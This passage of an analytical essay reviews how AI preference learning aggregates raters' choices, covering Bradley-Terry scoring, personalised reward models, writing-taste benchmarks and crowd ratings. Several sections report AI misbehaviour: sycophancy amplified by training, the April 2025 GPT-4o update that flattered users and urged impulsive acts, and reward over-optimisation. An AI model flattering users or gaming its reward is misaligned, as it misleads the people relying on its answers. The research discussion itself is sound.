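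Suppose a developer has three versions of a story, A, B and C. Fifty-five percent of readers like A best, then B, then C. The other 45% like B best, then C, then A. Readers always choose according to their own ranking, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair. The table compares the readers' choices with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model.

| Comparison | Readers who choose the first story | Model's prediction |
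|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. A majority prefers A to B, but the model ranks B first and predicts that only 37% of readers would choose A over it. B wins 72.5% of its comparisons because every reader prefers it to C, while A wins only 55%. One score per story can't reproduce all three results, so the model gets the result between A and B wrong in order to fit the other two more closely.

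*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if the developer samples all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their average chance of beating the others. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule, so training a reward model on many people's choices amounts to holding an election.

B is a defensible winner, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while 45% of readers like A least. But the result depends on things unrelated to how readers feel about A and B. A would have won if the developer had left out C, or if readers had compared A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, raise this concern about Arena's public leaderboard for chatbots, which uses the same kind of fit and shows voters new and highly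 ranked models more often than others.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Readers who love A can help it by claiming to prefer C to B, and if more than 35% of all readers do so, A overtakes B. Contractors who rate stories for an hourly wage have little reason to do this, but users who know their feedback shapes a product might do it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out to save most users a little time, and a few users may miss the chance to go to college as a result.

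When people's differences act like similar random noise on every output, a Bradley-Terry fit still ranks the outputs by average value. It gets this ranking wrong when the differences are concentrated on particular outputs, as with the grant.

### What comparisons reveal about strength of feeling

The low-income students lose out partly because a choice between two answers says little about how much it matters to the person choosing. Gölz and colleagues worked out how much harm this can do. They assume that each user privately values every output somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses between outputs according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

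P(user chooses A over B) = sigmoid( k × (value of A − value of B) )

A higher k means that people more reliably choose the output they value more. The distortion of a training method is the highest average value any one model could give users, divided by the average value the method's model gives them, in the population where this ratio is largest. The best possible distortion is 1.

Suppose there are many poems and k is 5. For 20% of readers, one unusual poem has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. For the remaining 80%, the unusual poem has a value of 0 and each of the others has a value of 0.1. The first group chooses the unusual poem over any other 99% of the time and the second group chooses it 38% of the time, so overall it wins 50% of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits 50–50. The unusual poem has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.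 But if each reader makes only one comparison, the data look the same as coin tosses, so no method can identify the unusual poem except by luck.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each user supplies one comparison and there are enough outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. Standard RLHF can do worse. Its distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4, if the model is free to move as far as it likes from its starting point. If training limits that movement, as it normally does, the worst case can grow exponentially with k. These are limits for populations designed to cause trouble, so they don't show how much real users lose.

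An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee for average value. It looks for an output, or a random mixture of outputs, that no alternative would beat on average in direct comparisons, instead of giving each output a single score. With the three stories, it would always choose A, which beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so 45% of readers would get the story they like least.

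No single story can please both groups, but a model that is given each reader's group can give everyone their favourite. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for doing this when groups overlap, for example when a reader is both under thirty and a parent. The method learns a recommendation for each group and blends the recommendations for all the groups a reader belongs to.

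Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They considered six groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise and working from home. In the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 with coffees served at random and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Learning one standard for everyone raised average satisfaction, but it left several groups worse off than random serving would have. The researchers had seen some of the coffee data before they chose the groups, so the results probably overstate how well their method works. The method also needs groups that predict taste, so knowing whether people work from home won't help if that has nothing to do with their taste in coffee.

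### Ways to represent several standards

The smallest change to a reward model is to have it predict a range of scores for each output. In one version of the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater chooses A over B is

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters choose A. If both spreads are 2, it predicts 64%. The spread represents differences between people, or between the criteria they use, so collecting more data won't make it disappear.

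Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on the data without labeling which comparisons were which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. For a model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, the rate was 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each distribution. That model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66% with or without this cautious ranking, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

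Such caution makes sense for dangerous answers, but in fiction it would favour a story that nobody minds over one that half of readers love. A range of scores also shows that people disagree, but not who holds which view.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 for tasks such as identifying toxic comments, trains a model to predict how each rater in the dataset would judge a new output. The developer decides who should sit on a jury, and the system combines the jurors' predicted verdicts. With the three stories, a jury of seven readers from the larger group and five from the smaller one would choose A over B, and reversing those numbers would change the choice to B. The result is still one verdict, but the developer has to decide openly whose taste counts, whereas with a standard reward model that depends on who happened to be in the rater pool.

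Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores outputs differently for different users without first sorting the users into groups. One network uses a few of a user's past choices to infer a hidden variable, a short list of numbers that summarises the user's taste. The reward model takes this list as an extra input when it scores an output. How quickly the method learns a user's taste depends on which choices the user has made. One choice between stories A and B is enough to tell which group a reader belongs to, but choices between B and C don't help because everyone prefers B to C.

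Another approach, LoRe, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds each user's score from components that all users share:

score for a user = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …

Everyone's data help train the components, and each user needs only a set of weights. Suppose one component tracks suspense and another atmosphere. Of the two lighthouse stories that tied on the rubric, the quiet one might score 1 for suspense and 4 for atmosphere, and the tense one 4 and 1. A reader who weights suspense at 0.8 and atmosphere at 0.2 would give the quiet story 1.6 and the tense one 3.4. A reader with the opposite weights would reverse the result. In practice the components come without names, so someone would have to study them to find out what they measure.

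### Personal taste in portraits

The PALATE system for portrait retouching adds a middle layer, because Wang and colleagues think that most personalised methods overlook what people with similar taste have in common. Its score has three parts:

score = shared score + group score + personal adjustment

The volunteers belonged to five groups with different aesthetic styles. Wang and colleagues first fit a personal adjustment for each volunteer, then use those adjustments to improve the group scores, and then use the group scores to improve the shared score. They repeat this cycle five times. For a new user, they freeze the shared and group scores and fit only the personal adjustment, which takes up 512 bytes. A million adjustments would need about 512 megabytes, so storage is no obstacle to giving everyone their own standard.

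The researchers trained the system on rankings from 17 volunteers and tested it on six others and on portraits it had not seen. It predicted 72.8% of the six volunteers' choices between two retouched versions, compared with 58.1% for PickScore, the best existing model tested. Modeling personal taste contributed little to this improvement. The shared score alone was right 71.8% of the time, so most of the advantage over PickScore probably came from training on retouched portraits. Using the right group's score raised accuracy by 1 point, and using the wrong group's score lowered it by about 2. A further adjustment based on 50 of the user's own rankings added only 0.1 points. A simpler personal adjustment, without safeguards against relying too heavily on a few rankings, made the predictions worse.

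### Personal taste in research ideas

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data from each person. Two PhD researchers rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real requests for research ideas, on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models, which the paper also counts as researchers, rated the same ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each researcher's ratings, then used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model to propose ideas the researcher would like.

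The training reward was the predicted taste score minus penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work, proposing an impractical study or writing too much. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that confident phrasing wouldn't raise its score.

Each reward model predicted its own researcher's preferences better than the other four did. For the first PhD researcher, the model trained on their own ratings was right on 76.6% of pairs, and the model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings was right on 74.7%. For the second, their own model was right on 80.0% and the first researcher's model on 74.6%. Models trained on the language models' ratings did much worse, at 46% to 67%, though they also had different inputs. The two researchers had similar taste, and a language model would have been a poor substitute for either.

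The evidence that TIGER tailors ideas to a particular person's taste is weaker. One PhD researcher preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, they would have picked TIGER's ideas in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time. Neither compared ideas tailored to their own taste with ideas tailored to the other's, which would have been the most direct test. The language models did make such comparisons and consistently favoured the ideas tailored to them.

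Gu and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed, using one of the language models as the judge. The judge chose the full system's ideas over those from a version without the taste score in 67% of pairs, and over those from a version without the quality penalties in 91%. General competence affected the judge's choices more than personal taste did, even though the system had learned that judge's taste.

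Few researchers would rate 2,000 ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers for only 15 comparisons each. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It starts with weights that reflect the field's overall preferences, then adjusts them for each researcher. It can also add personal rules for cases when a criterion's importance depends on context.

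"Hindsight" refers to how the system learns the shared part. During training, a teacher model receives information about what happened after a proposal, such as citations and later research. When the system misjudges a proposal, the teacher uses this information to suggest changes to the system's scoring guide and rules. The researchers reject any change that reveals the outcome, and the finished system receives only information available at the time of the proposal.

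Fan and colleagues tested the system on ten more comparisons from each researcher. A prediction counted only if the system made it with the proposals in both orders, and comparisons counted for more when the researcher was confident. The system scored 69.3%, ahead of variational preference learning at 62.9% and LoRe at 59.5%. Here too, most of the score came from the shared part, since the system scored 68.0% without any personal data. That 1.3-point difference amounts to about one of the 70 test comparisons.

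| System and person | Data from the person | Accuracy without those data | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALATE, six volunteers | 50 rankings each | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| Hindsight distillation, seven researchers | 15 comparisons each | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| TIGER, first PhD researcher | 1,600 ratings | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| TIGER, second PhD researcher | 1,600 ratings | 74.6% | 80.0% |

The figures without personal data use the right group's score for PALATE and the other PhD researcher's reward model for TIGER. The rows measure different things, but in each, a model trained on other suitable people achieves most of the performance of one that uses personal data. This may be because people agree on most pairs. If so, even a perfect model of someone's taste could improve only the minority of predictions where that person differs from the rest, though those may matter most to a user. Two of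 the quantum researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, so no single ranking could have suited both.

### How much one person can teach a model

The small gains could also mean that 15 comparisons are too few. But if a developer waits for each user to supply hundreds, almost everyone will in practice get the shared standard. With only a handful of comparisons, the developer may mistake a few careless clicks for a user's real preferences.

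Supporters of personalisation can reply that a system doesn't have to learn a whole standard from each person. With groups, shared components or population-wide weights, it only has to learn how each person differs from others. The developer can also ask about outputs that people disagree on, since a system learns nothing about a user from a choice between two coffees if everyone prefers the same one. Brodkey and colleagues needed only one comparison per person because they knew each person's age and habits, and could pool the answers of similar people. Without such information or several choices from the same user, a system can't identify whose taste it is learning. Personalisation therefore requires users to either answer more questions or give up some privacy by letting the developer know more about them.

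### Giving people more of what they like

Personalisation could also work too well. A reward model trained on someone's past choices learns what they already enjoy. Trained on the choices of Hume's reader at twenty, it would have kept recommending Ovid and might have delayed his discovery of Horace. The person who realised they wanted a neighbourhood café only after seeing several modern coffee shops would have had the same problem. At worst, personalisation turns into sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of a better answer. For example, a researcher who likes ambitious proposals might stop hearing when a proposal is impractical.

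TIGER suggests a partial answer, because its penalties for inaccurate or impractical ideas don't depend on the researcher's taste. A developer can let users decide how much suspense they want in a story without letting them decide whether a medical answer is true. This protects accuracy, but to broaden users' taste, a system would also have to show them some things it doesn't expect them to like, and give recent choices more weight than old ones. None of the three systems in the table has been shown to develop its users' taste. When 20 researchers explored proposals with Fan and colleagues' system, they engaged more with its suggestions than with those of a language model given only their past choices. That doesn't show that their taste developed, because users would probably also engage more with a system that flattered them.

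### Keeping a standard in common

Hume's readers could argue about whether Milton was better than Ogilby because they assumed the answer was the same for everyone. If every user has a private score, "better" comes to mean "better for me", which makes it harder to criticise a model's work or tell whether a new model is an improvement. A novelist who disagreed with a criterion would have to object to millions of slightly different versions of it.

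In practice, personalised systems still share a lot across users. Fan and colleagues use the same six criteria to score everyone's proposals, and researchers differ only in how they value the results. Two people can then agree that a proposal is novel but narrow and still disagree about whether to pursue it, as happens in many arguments about quality. PALATE's predictions come mostly from its shared score, which could serve as a public standard on its own.

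Some researchers also think AI models are already too similar. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a social media page, beginning "Empower Your Journey". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

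Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that answers to the same request that express different ideas typically have a similarity score of about 0.7, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the original figures suggest. Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. They might also be similar, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

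Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models, 80.5% involved a river. Asking models to write like a poet known for startling imagery made the wording of their metaphors on various topics more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but it didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues don't know why models converge. Shared training data, training on other models' outputs and training on preferences are all possible causes, so their results don't show that a single standard causes the convergence. The results do point to a limit on what personal reward models can achieve. If a generator produces eight metaphors and all of them are about rivers, even a perfect model of someone's taste can only pick the one they like best of those eight.

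## Whether learned scores track quality or features that accompany it

A reward model can often predict people's choices from features that usually accompany quality. Good summaries tend to have few spelling mistakes, and thorough answers tend to be long. A model that rewards correct spelling and length will therefore agree with raters much of the time. Its weakness shows only when both texts are spelled correctly and the shorter one is better.

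### Texts with nothing obviously wrong

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of text pairs chosen to expose this weakness. It has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers screened the pairs for differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Eleven people with professional writing backgrounds, four of them for English, scored the texts from 0 (incoherent) to 3 (original and good enough to publish). In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, a large difference on that scale.

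Standard reward models, which give each text a single score, picked the preferred text in a pair 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models from 2025 that judged the pairs without special training averaged 53.9%, although the best reached 68.7% in English.

The benchmark's most quoted figure, 81.8%, is the accuracy of one generative reward model, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1-Qwen2.5, on the English pairs, though the abstract presents it as the accuracy of generative reward models as a group. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, a related model twice its size scored about 62.5% in both languages, and the lowest generative results were around 50%. Writing out reasoning may help, but these results are weak evidence for it, especially since the reasoning models among the untrained judges did no better than the others.

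The benchmark's results table appears to contain a copying mistake, because two unrelated reward models, one from Skywork and one that Nvidia built for maths, have nearly identical English rows and the same 46.8% average. Correcting it could shift the 52.7% a little. Ying and colleagues also emphasise how unstable the models are across genres, but the percentages imply only about 25 English poems and 23 scripts. The length matching was loose too, since the preferred English texts had a median of 962 words and the rejected ones 792. If anything, that makes the main result more striking, because a reward model that simply scored longer texts higher would probably have beaten chance.

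### What upvotes teach

The same kind of reward model did much better in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories and tested them on 2,480 newer pairs. Their best Bradley-Terry model picked the more popular story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general language model they tried.

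Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers tried to remove the other influences. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers only used pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Longer stories won 65% of those pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without the length correction, a small reward model trained on a million pairs levelled off at 70% accuracy and scored the longer story higher in most cases. When the researchers ignored posting times, it levelled off at 65%. The smaller dataset with both corrections worked better than either.

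But the score didn't generalize well. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write new stories for 40 of the prompts, and asked 46 online raters to compare the story their reward model ranked highest for each prompt with the one it ranked lowest. Raters chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, even though the score should be most reliable on such extreme pairs. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four of other researchers' tests of writing quality, and 67% on a fifth.

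Some of that shortfall may come from disagreement among raters, which limits how accurate any score can be. Still, the model seems to have learned a good deal about what does well on one forum. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, which help a 500-word story on Reddit but are less useful in a eulogy. Training the generative version to write out its reasoning lowered its accuracy to 72%, so reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem either.

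*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of which features the scores pick up. It tested whether reward models and language models could choose the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reward models generally did better when the preferred story stood out for its fluency than for its creativity or characters. They also tended to favour AI-written stories over human ones. The labels came from the votes of four language models, which people then checked, so judges that resemble those models may have an advantage.

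### A test that anyone could pass

High scores can mislead as well. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TasteBench, for which three experts chose the better-crafted item in each of 250 pairs. The pairs covered visual design, branding, books and technical work such as software interfaces. A program that always chooses the first item scores 95.6%, because the researchers had usually put the good item first. A program that looks for a telltale word in the file names scores 91.2%.

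Both faults are easy to fix, and Wu and colleagues shuffled the order before testing five AI models. All five still got every branding, book and technology pair right, and between 84% and 91% of the visual ones. Most of the pairs were probably too easy, since the experts agreed unanimously on 247 of the 250. Wu and colleagues sensibly treat a category in which every model scores 100% as unmeasured rather than solved.

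An accuracy figure for taste therefore means little on its own. Models look perfect on TasteBench's book covers and close to useless on WritingPreferenceBench or Anthropic's TASTE benchmark of research proposals, and much of the difference must come from how the researchers chose the pairs. Knowing what a rule that ignores the content would score makes the figure easier to interpret.

### What people reward in conversation

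Predicting people's choices is only useful if the choices are good. The largest recent study of whether people choose well is HUMAINE, run by Prolific, a company that recruits raters and sells access to them. Prolific has a business interest in showing that ordinary people have good judgement, but few others have this much data.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a study in which each participant talks to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them. Participants then compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, and trust and ethics, and pick an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 members of the public in the UK and US had compared 51 models and cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

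Prolific first tried to predict the winner from measures of the conversations, such as length, hedging and flattery, and from a language model's quality ratings. It got about 66% right, and nothing it tried raised that by much. Having a language model read both conversations and pick the winner changed the figure by about a point, even when the model also saw the rater's past reasoning.

In another attempt, a language model suggested features that might explain people's choices, such as whether an answer named its sources or committed to a recommendation. The model explained the choices confidently, but when Prolific had the conversations scored for these features without revealing the winners, using the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse. This should worry anyone who infers rubrics from choices, because a convincing explanation of someone's preference can be useless for predicting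 their next choice.

Prolific points out that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings. The match with the 66% ceiling on correct predictions of people's choices is probably a coincidence, since a share of variance and a rate of correct predictions measure different things, though Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The other third of choices might depend on something real that nobody has managed to measure, or people might choose differently on another day.

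Raters' age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in how they judged. The way they weighed the four dimensions was more distinctive. In about 42% of votes, the winner was better on almost every dimension. In 41%, it was better on some dimensions and tied on the rest, and in 17%, people chose a model that they had rated worse on at least one dimension. Prolific divided these three groups into finer patterns and found that people repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even on different topics.

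Demographics affect the overall rankings, because small differences add up over thousands of votes. Some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other.

### Substance, flattery and length

Prolific then compared "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, with "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer won while being wordier or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common, so Prolific claims that people favour substance over surface by about 2.5 to 1.

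The gap between the two kinds of win fell from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of contests decided on surface rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If those contests are the less common kind of win, the ratio between the two kinds is now closer to 1.7 to 1, and about three quarters of votes are neither. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more near-ties to be decided by flattery.

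The table shows how much each feature helps an answer win. An odds ratio of 1.28 means an answer one standard deviation ahead on a feature wins an otherwise even contest 56% of the time, and 1.12 means 53%. The last column controls for how strong each model is overall.

| Feature | All votes pooled | Controlling for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal (substance) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
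| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Wordiness | 0.94 | 0.96 |

People therefore reward flattery, though less than substance. They also reward unearned confidence, since the answer that better expressed uncertainty did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Models built to reason before answering wrote some of the most helpful and complete answers but ranked in the bottom half, which Prolific thinks is because people found them clinical.

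Prolific's finding on length seems to conflict with results from LitBench, where longer stories won 65% of pairs, and from OpenAI's summaries, but the measures may differ. Prolific reports that only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the pair, yet wordiness made almost no difference to which answer won. Both can be true only if most pairs tied on wordiness, so the measure can't be a simple word count. It may be closer to padding, which people dislike even when they like long answers with a lot of content.

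A language model scored all these features, which is a bigger weakness than Prolific's commercial interest. If the model is biased toward polished answers, its scores for substance will partly reflect polish. It may also have seen users' replies in the conversations and rated an answer as effective because the user sounded pleased.

Controlling for model strength lowers the estimated reward for sycophancy from 1.33 to 1.12, which suggests that models that win a lot are, on average, somewhat more flattering. They may win partly because they flatter, in which case the control removes some of the real effect and 1.12 is too low. Prolific says that about 60% of the pooled reward comes from weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models mostly lose, so their flattery would lower the pooled figure.

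### How training exaggerates a flaw

A score that slightly favors flattery does little harm if a developer only uses it to rank finished models. When Prolific recalculated its ranking without the influence of sycophancy, length and ungrounded confidence, the order barely changed. Training a model on the score is riskier, because training pushes the model toward whatever the score rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

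Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this over-optimisation at OpenAI in 2022. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and eventually fell.

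One way to optimise against a score is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. For this method, the gain in true quality followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. For this method, that divergence is roughly log n − 1 when n is large. The constant a reflects how useful the score is at first, and b reflects how quickly its errors reduce the gain as d grows. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, keeping the best of 6 answers gains about 0.74 and the best of 150 gains 1.0. The best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, so nearly all the extra searching went into finding answers that score well without being better.

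More comparisons improve the score, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show how slowly that pays off. They prove that in a simplified model of training, the gain can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the brackets sets the limit. If K is the larger one, optimising harder can't raise the limit and may do damage, so a developer should let K grow only in line with the logarithm of the amount of data.

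Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best quality they could reach rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling it from 2.5 would take about 130 billion. A curve based on log M fitted nearly as well in some tests, so the exact shape isn't settled, but the returns diminish quickly either way. Ban and colleagues' results with real votes on images followed the same pattern.

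Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it across model sizes and training methods, including direct preference optimisation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a real product was an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

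OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The thumbs data are a plausible but unproven cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately.

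Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

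OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That seems right, because a thumbs-up records how an answer felt when the user read it, before they had acted on the advice or noticed that the model praised everything. Two days of general use, including user feedback, helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong.

### A preference for the familiar

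In fiction and poetry there is often nobody to flatter, but raters have another bias that matters more there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines typicality bias as a systematic preference for familiar, typical text over novel alternatives. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2025 as a cause of repetitive AI writing, treat it as a bonus for text that the starting model was already likely to produce:

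r = quality + α × log P_start

Substituting this into the exact solution for the best model, given at the start, produces

P_best = P_start^(1 + α/β) × exp( quality / β ) / Z

When α is above 0, the exponent is above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, even if all the answers are equally good.

Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers and to six other things in 10% each. Readers think all seven metaphors are equally good, but slightly prefer familiar ones. With α at 0.1, they choose the river over any one of the others 53% of the time, a preference most of them wouldn't notice in themselves. If β is also 0.1, the exponent is 2, and training raises the river's share from 40% to 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 73%.

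Typicality bias could help explain the sameness that Jiang and colleagues found in *Artificial Hivemind*, but there are other possible explanations. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced the loss of variety to preference training, since models trained only to imitate examples kept their variety. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA drew answers that all meant the same thing. However, TruthfulQA asks factual questions, for which users often want answers that agree.

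The same paper also cites a case in which researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about someone called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can pick up a cliché by imitation, even if raters don't favor it.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no new training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. This gives less likely answers a chance to appear. Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists some that keep good but unusual answers in the data and one that rewards novelty and surprise directly.

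### Poor choices or amplified ones

This evidence has two possible interpretations. Either raters choose poorly and models trained on their choices learn to produce poor outputs, or the choices are mostly sound and training amplifies a small flaw in them. A developer who believes the first should look for better raters, while one who believes the second should correct the score or optimise it less.

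The blog Astral Codex Ten theorizes that a model trained to impress untrained raters learns a few tricks that sound literary until the reader stops to think. One is the "eyeball kick," a borrowed term for the flashy images that fill AI fiction, such as laughter that pools on the floorboards like liquid amber. This explanation is a guess, since the blog says only that the models in its examples were "likely" trained this way. But it fits Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that general readers didn't mind the AI-sounding passages that experts disliked.

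The case that RLHF amplifies sycophancy is more mathematical. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that earlier evidence is mostly observational and often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises that paper's analysis, which is roughly that training will make a model more agreeable if the starting model's agreeable answers score higher on average than its other answers.

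Suppose a reward model learns exactly the odds ratio of 1.12 that HUMAINE reports for sycophancy, and a developer trains a model on it with β at 0.1. Suppose also that, before training, the model was equally likely to give either of two equally good answers, one of them a standard deviation more flattering. After training, the odds of it giving the more flattering answer of the two are 1.12¹⁰, or about 3 to 1. It therefore gives that answer 76% of the time, although people preferred it 53% of the time.

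Training also amplifies good judgement. By the same arithmetic, an answer one standard deviation better in substance rises from 56% to 92%. Flattery therefore does most of its harm when the answers are about equally good, and Prolific's data suggest that near-ties are becoming more common.

Amplification seems to be the more general problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the model that supplied the labels also defined quality, so the labels were correct by definition, but over-optimisation still happened. Expert raters would not remove this risk, because a reward model trained on their choices would still have errors.

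But amplification can't be the full explanation. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release were judging the finished model, with its flattery already exaggerated, and still seemed to like it. HUMAINE's support for crowd judgments also comes from conversations in which people wanted something and could often tell whether they had got it, so it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise a good short story.

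Astral Codex Ten defines bad taste in terms of cheap tricks that become irritating through overuse, which points to a problem that neither reading quite captures. A rater who sees the liquid amber once has no reason to be tired of it and may reasonably prefer that story to a duller one. Thousands of such choices can each be sensible and still produce a model that nobody wants to read for long. Having better judges rate single stories might not solve this, although experts who have read a lot of AI fiction would tire of the tricks sooner. A developer could instead show raters twenty stories by each model and ask which model they would rather keep reading.

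## What disagreement between raters means

When two raters choose different stories, the preference data record that they disagreed but not why. Researchers who collect human labels for language data have traditionally treated most disagreement as error and kept the majority's answer. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Plank argued that this throws away information, because people also disagree when a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. But some disagreement is error, so a developer needs a way to distinguish it from the other kinds.

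Suppose two raters are asked which of two eulogies for the same teacher is better. One picks the plain eulogy and the other picks the one full of jokes. One rater may have skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. One may have had no opinion and chosen only because the form required an answer. They may have interpreted the question differently, with one taking "better" to mean better written and the other taking it to mean better to read aloud to a grieving family. Or they may have read carefully and understood the question the same way, but had different tastes.

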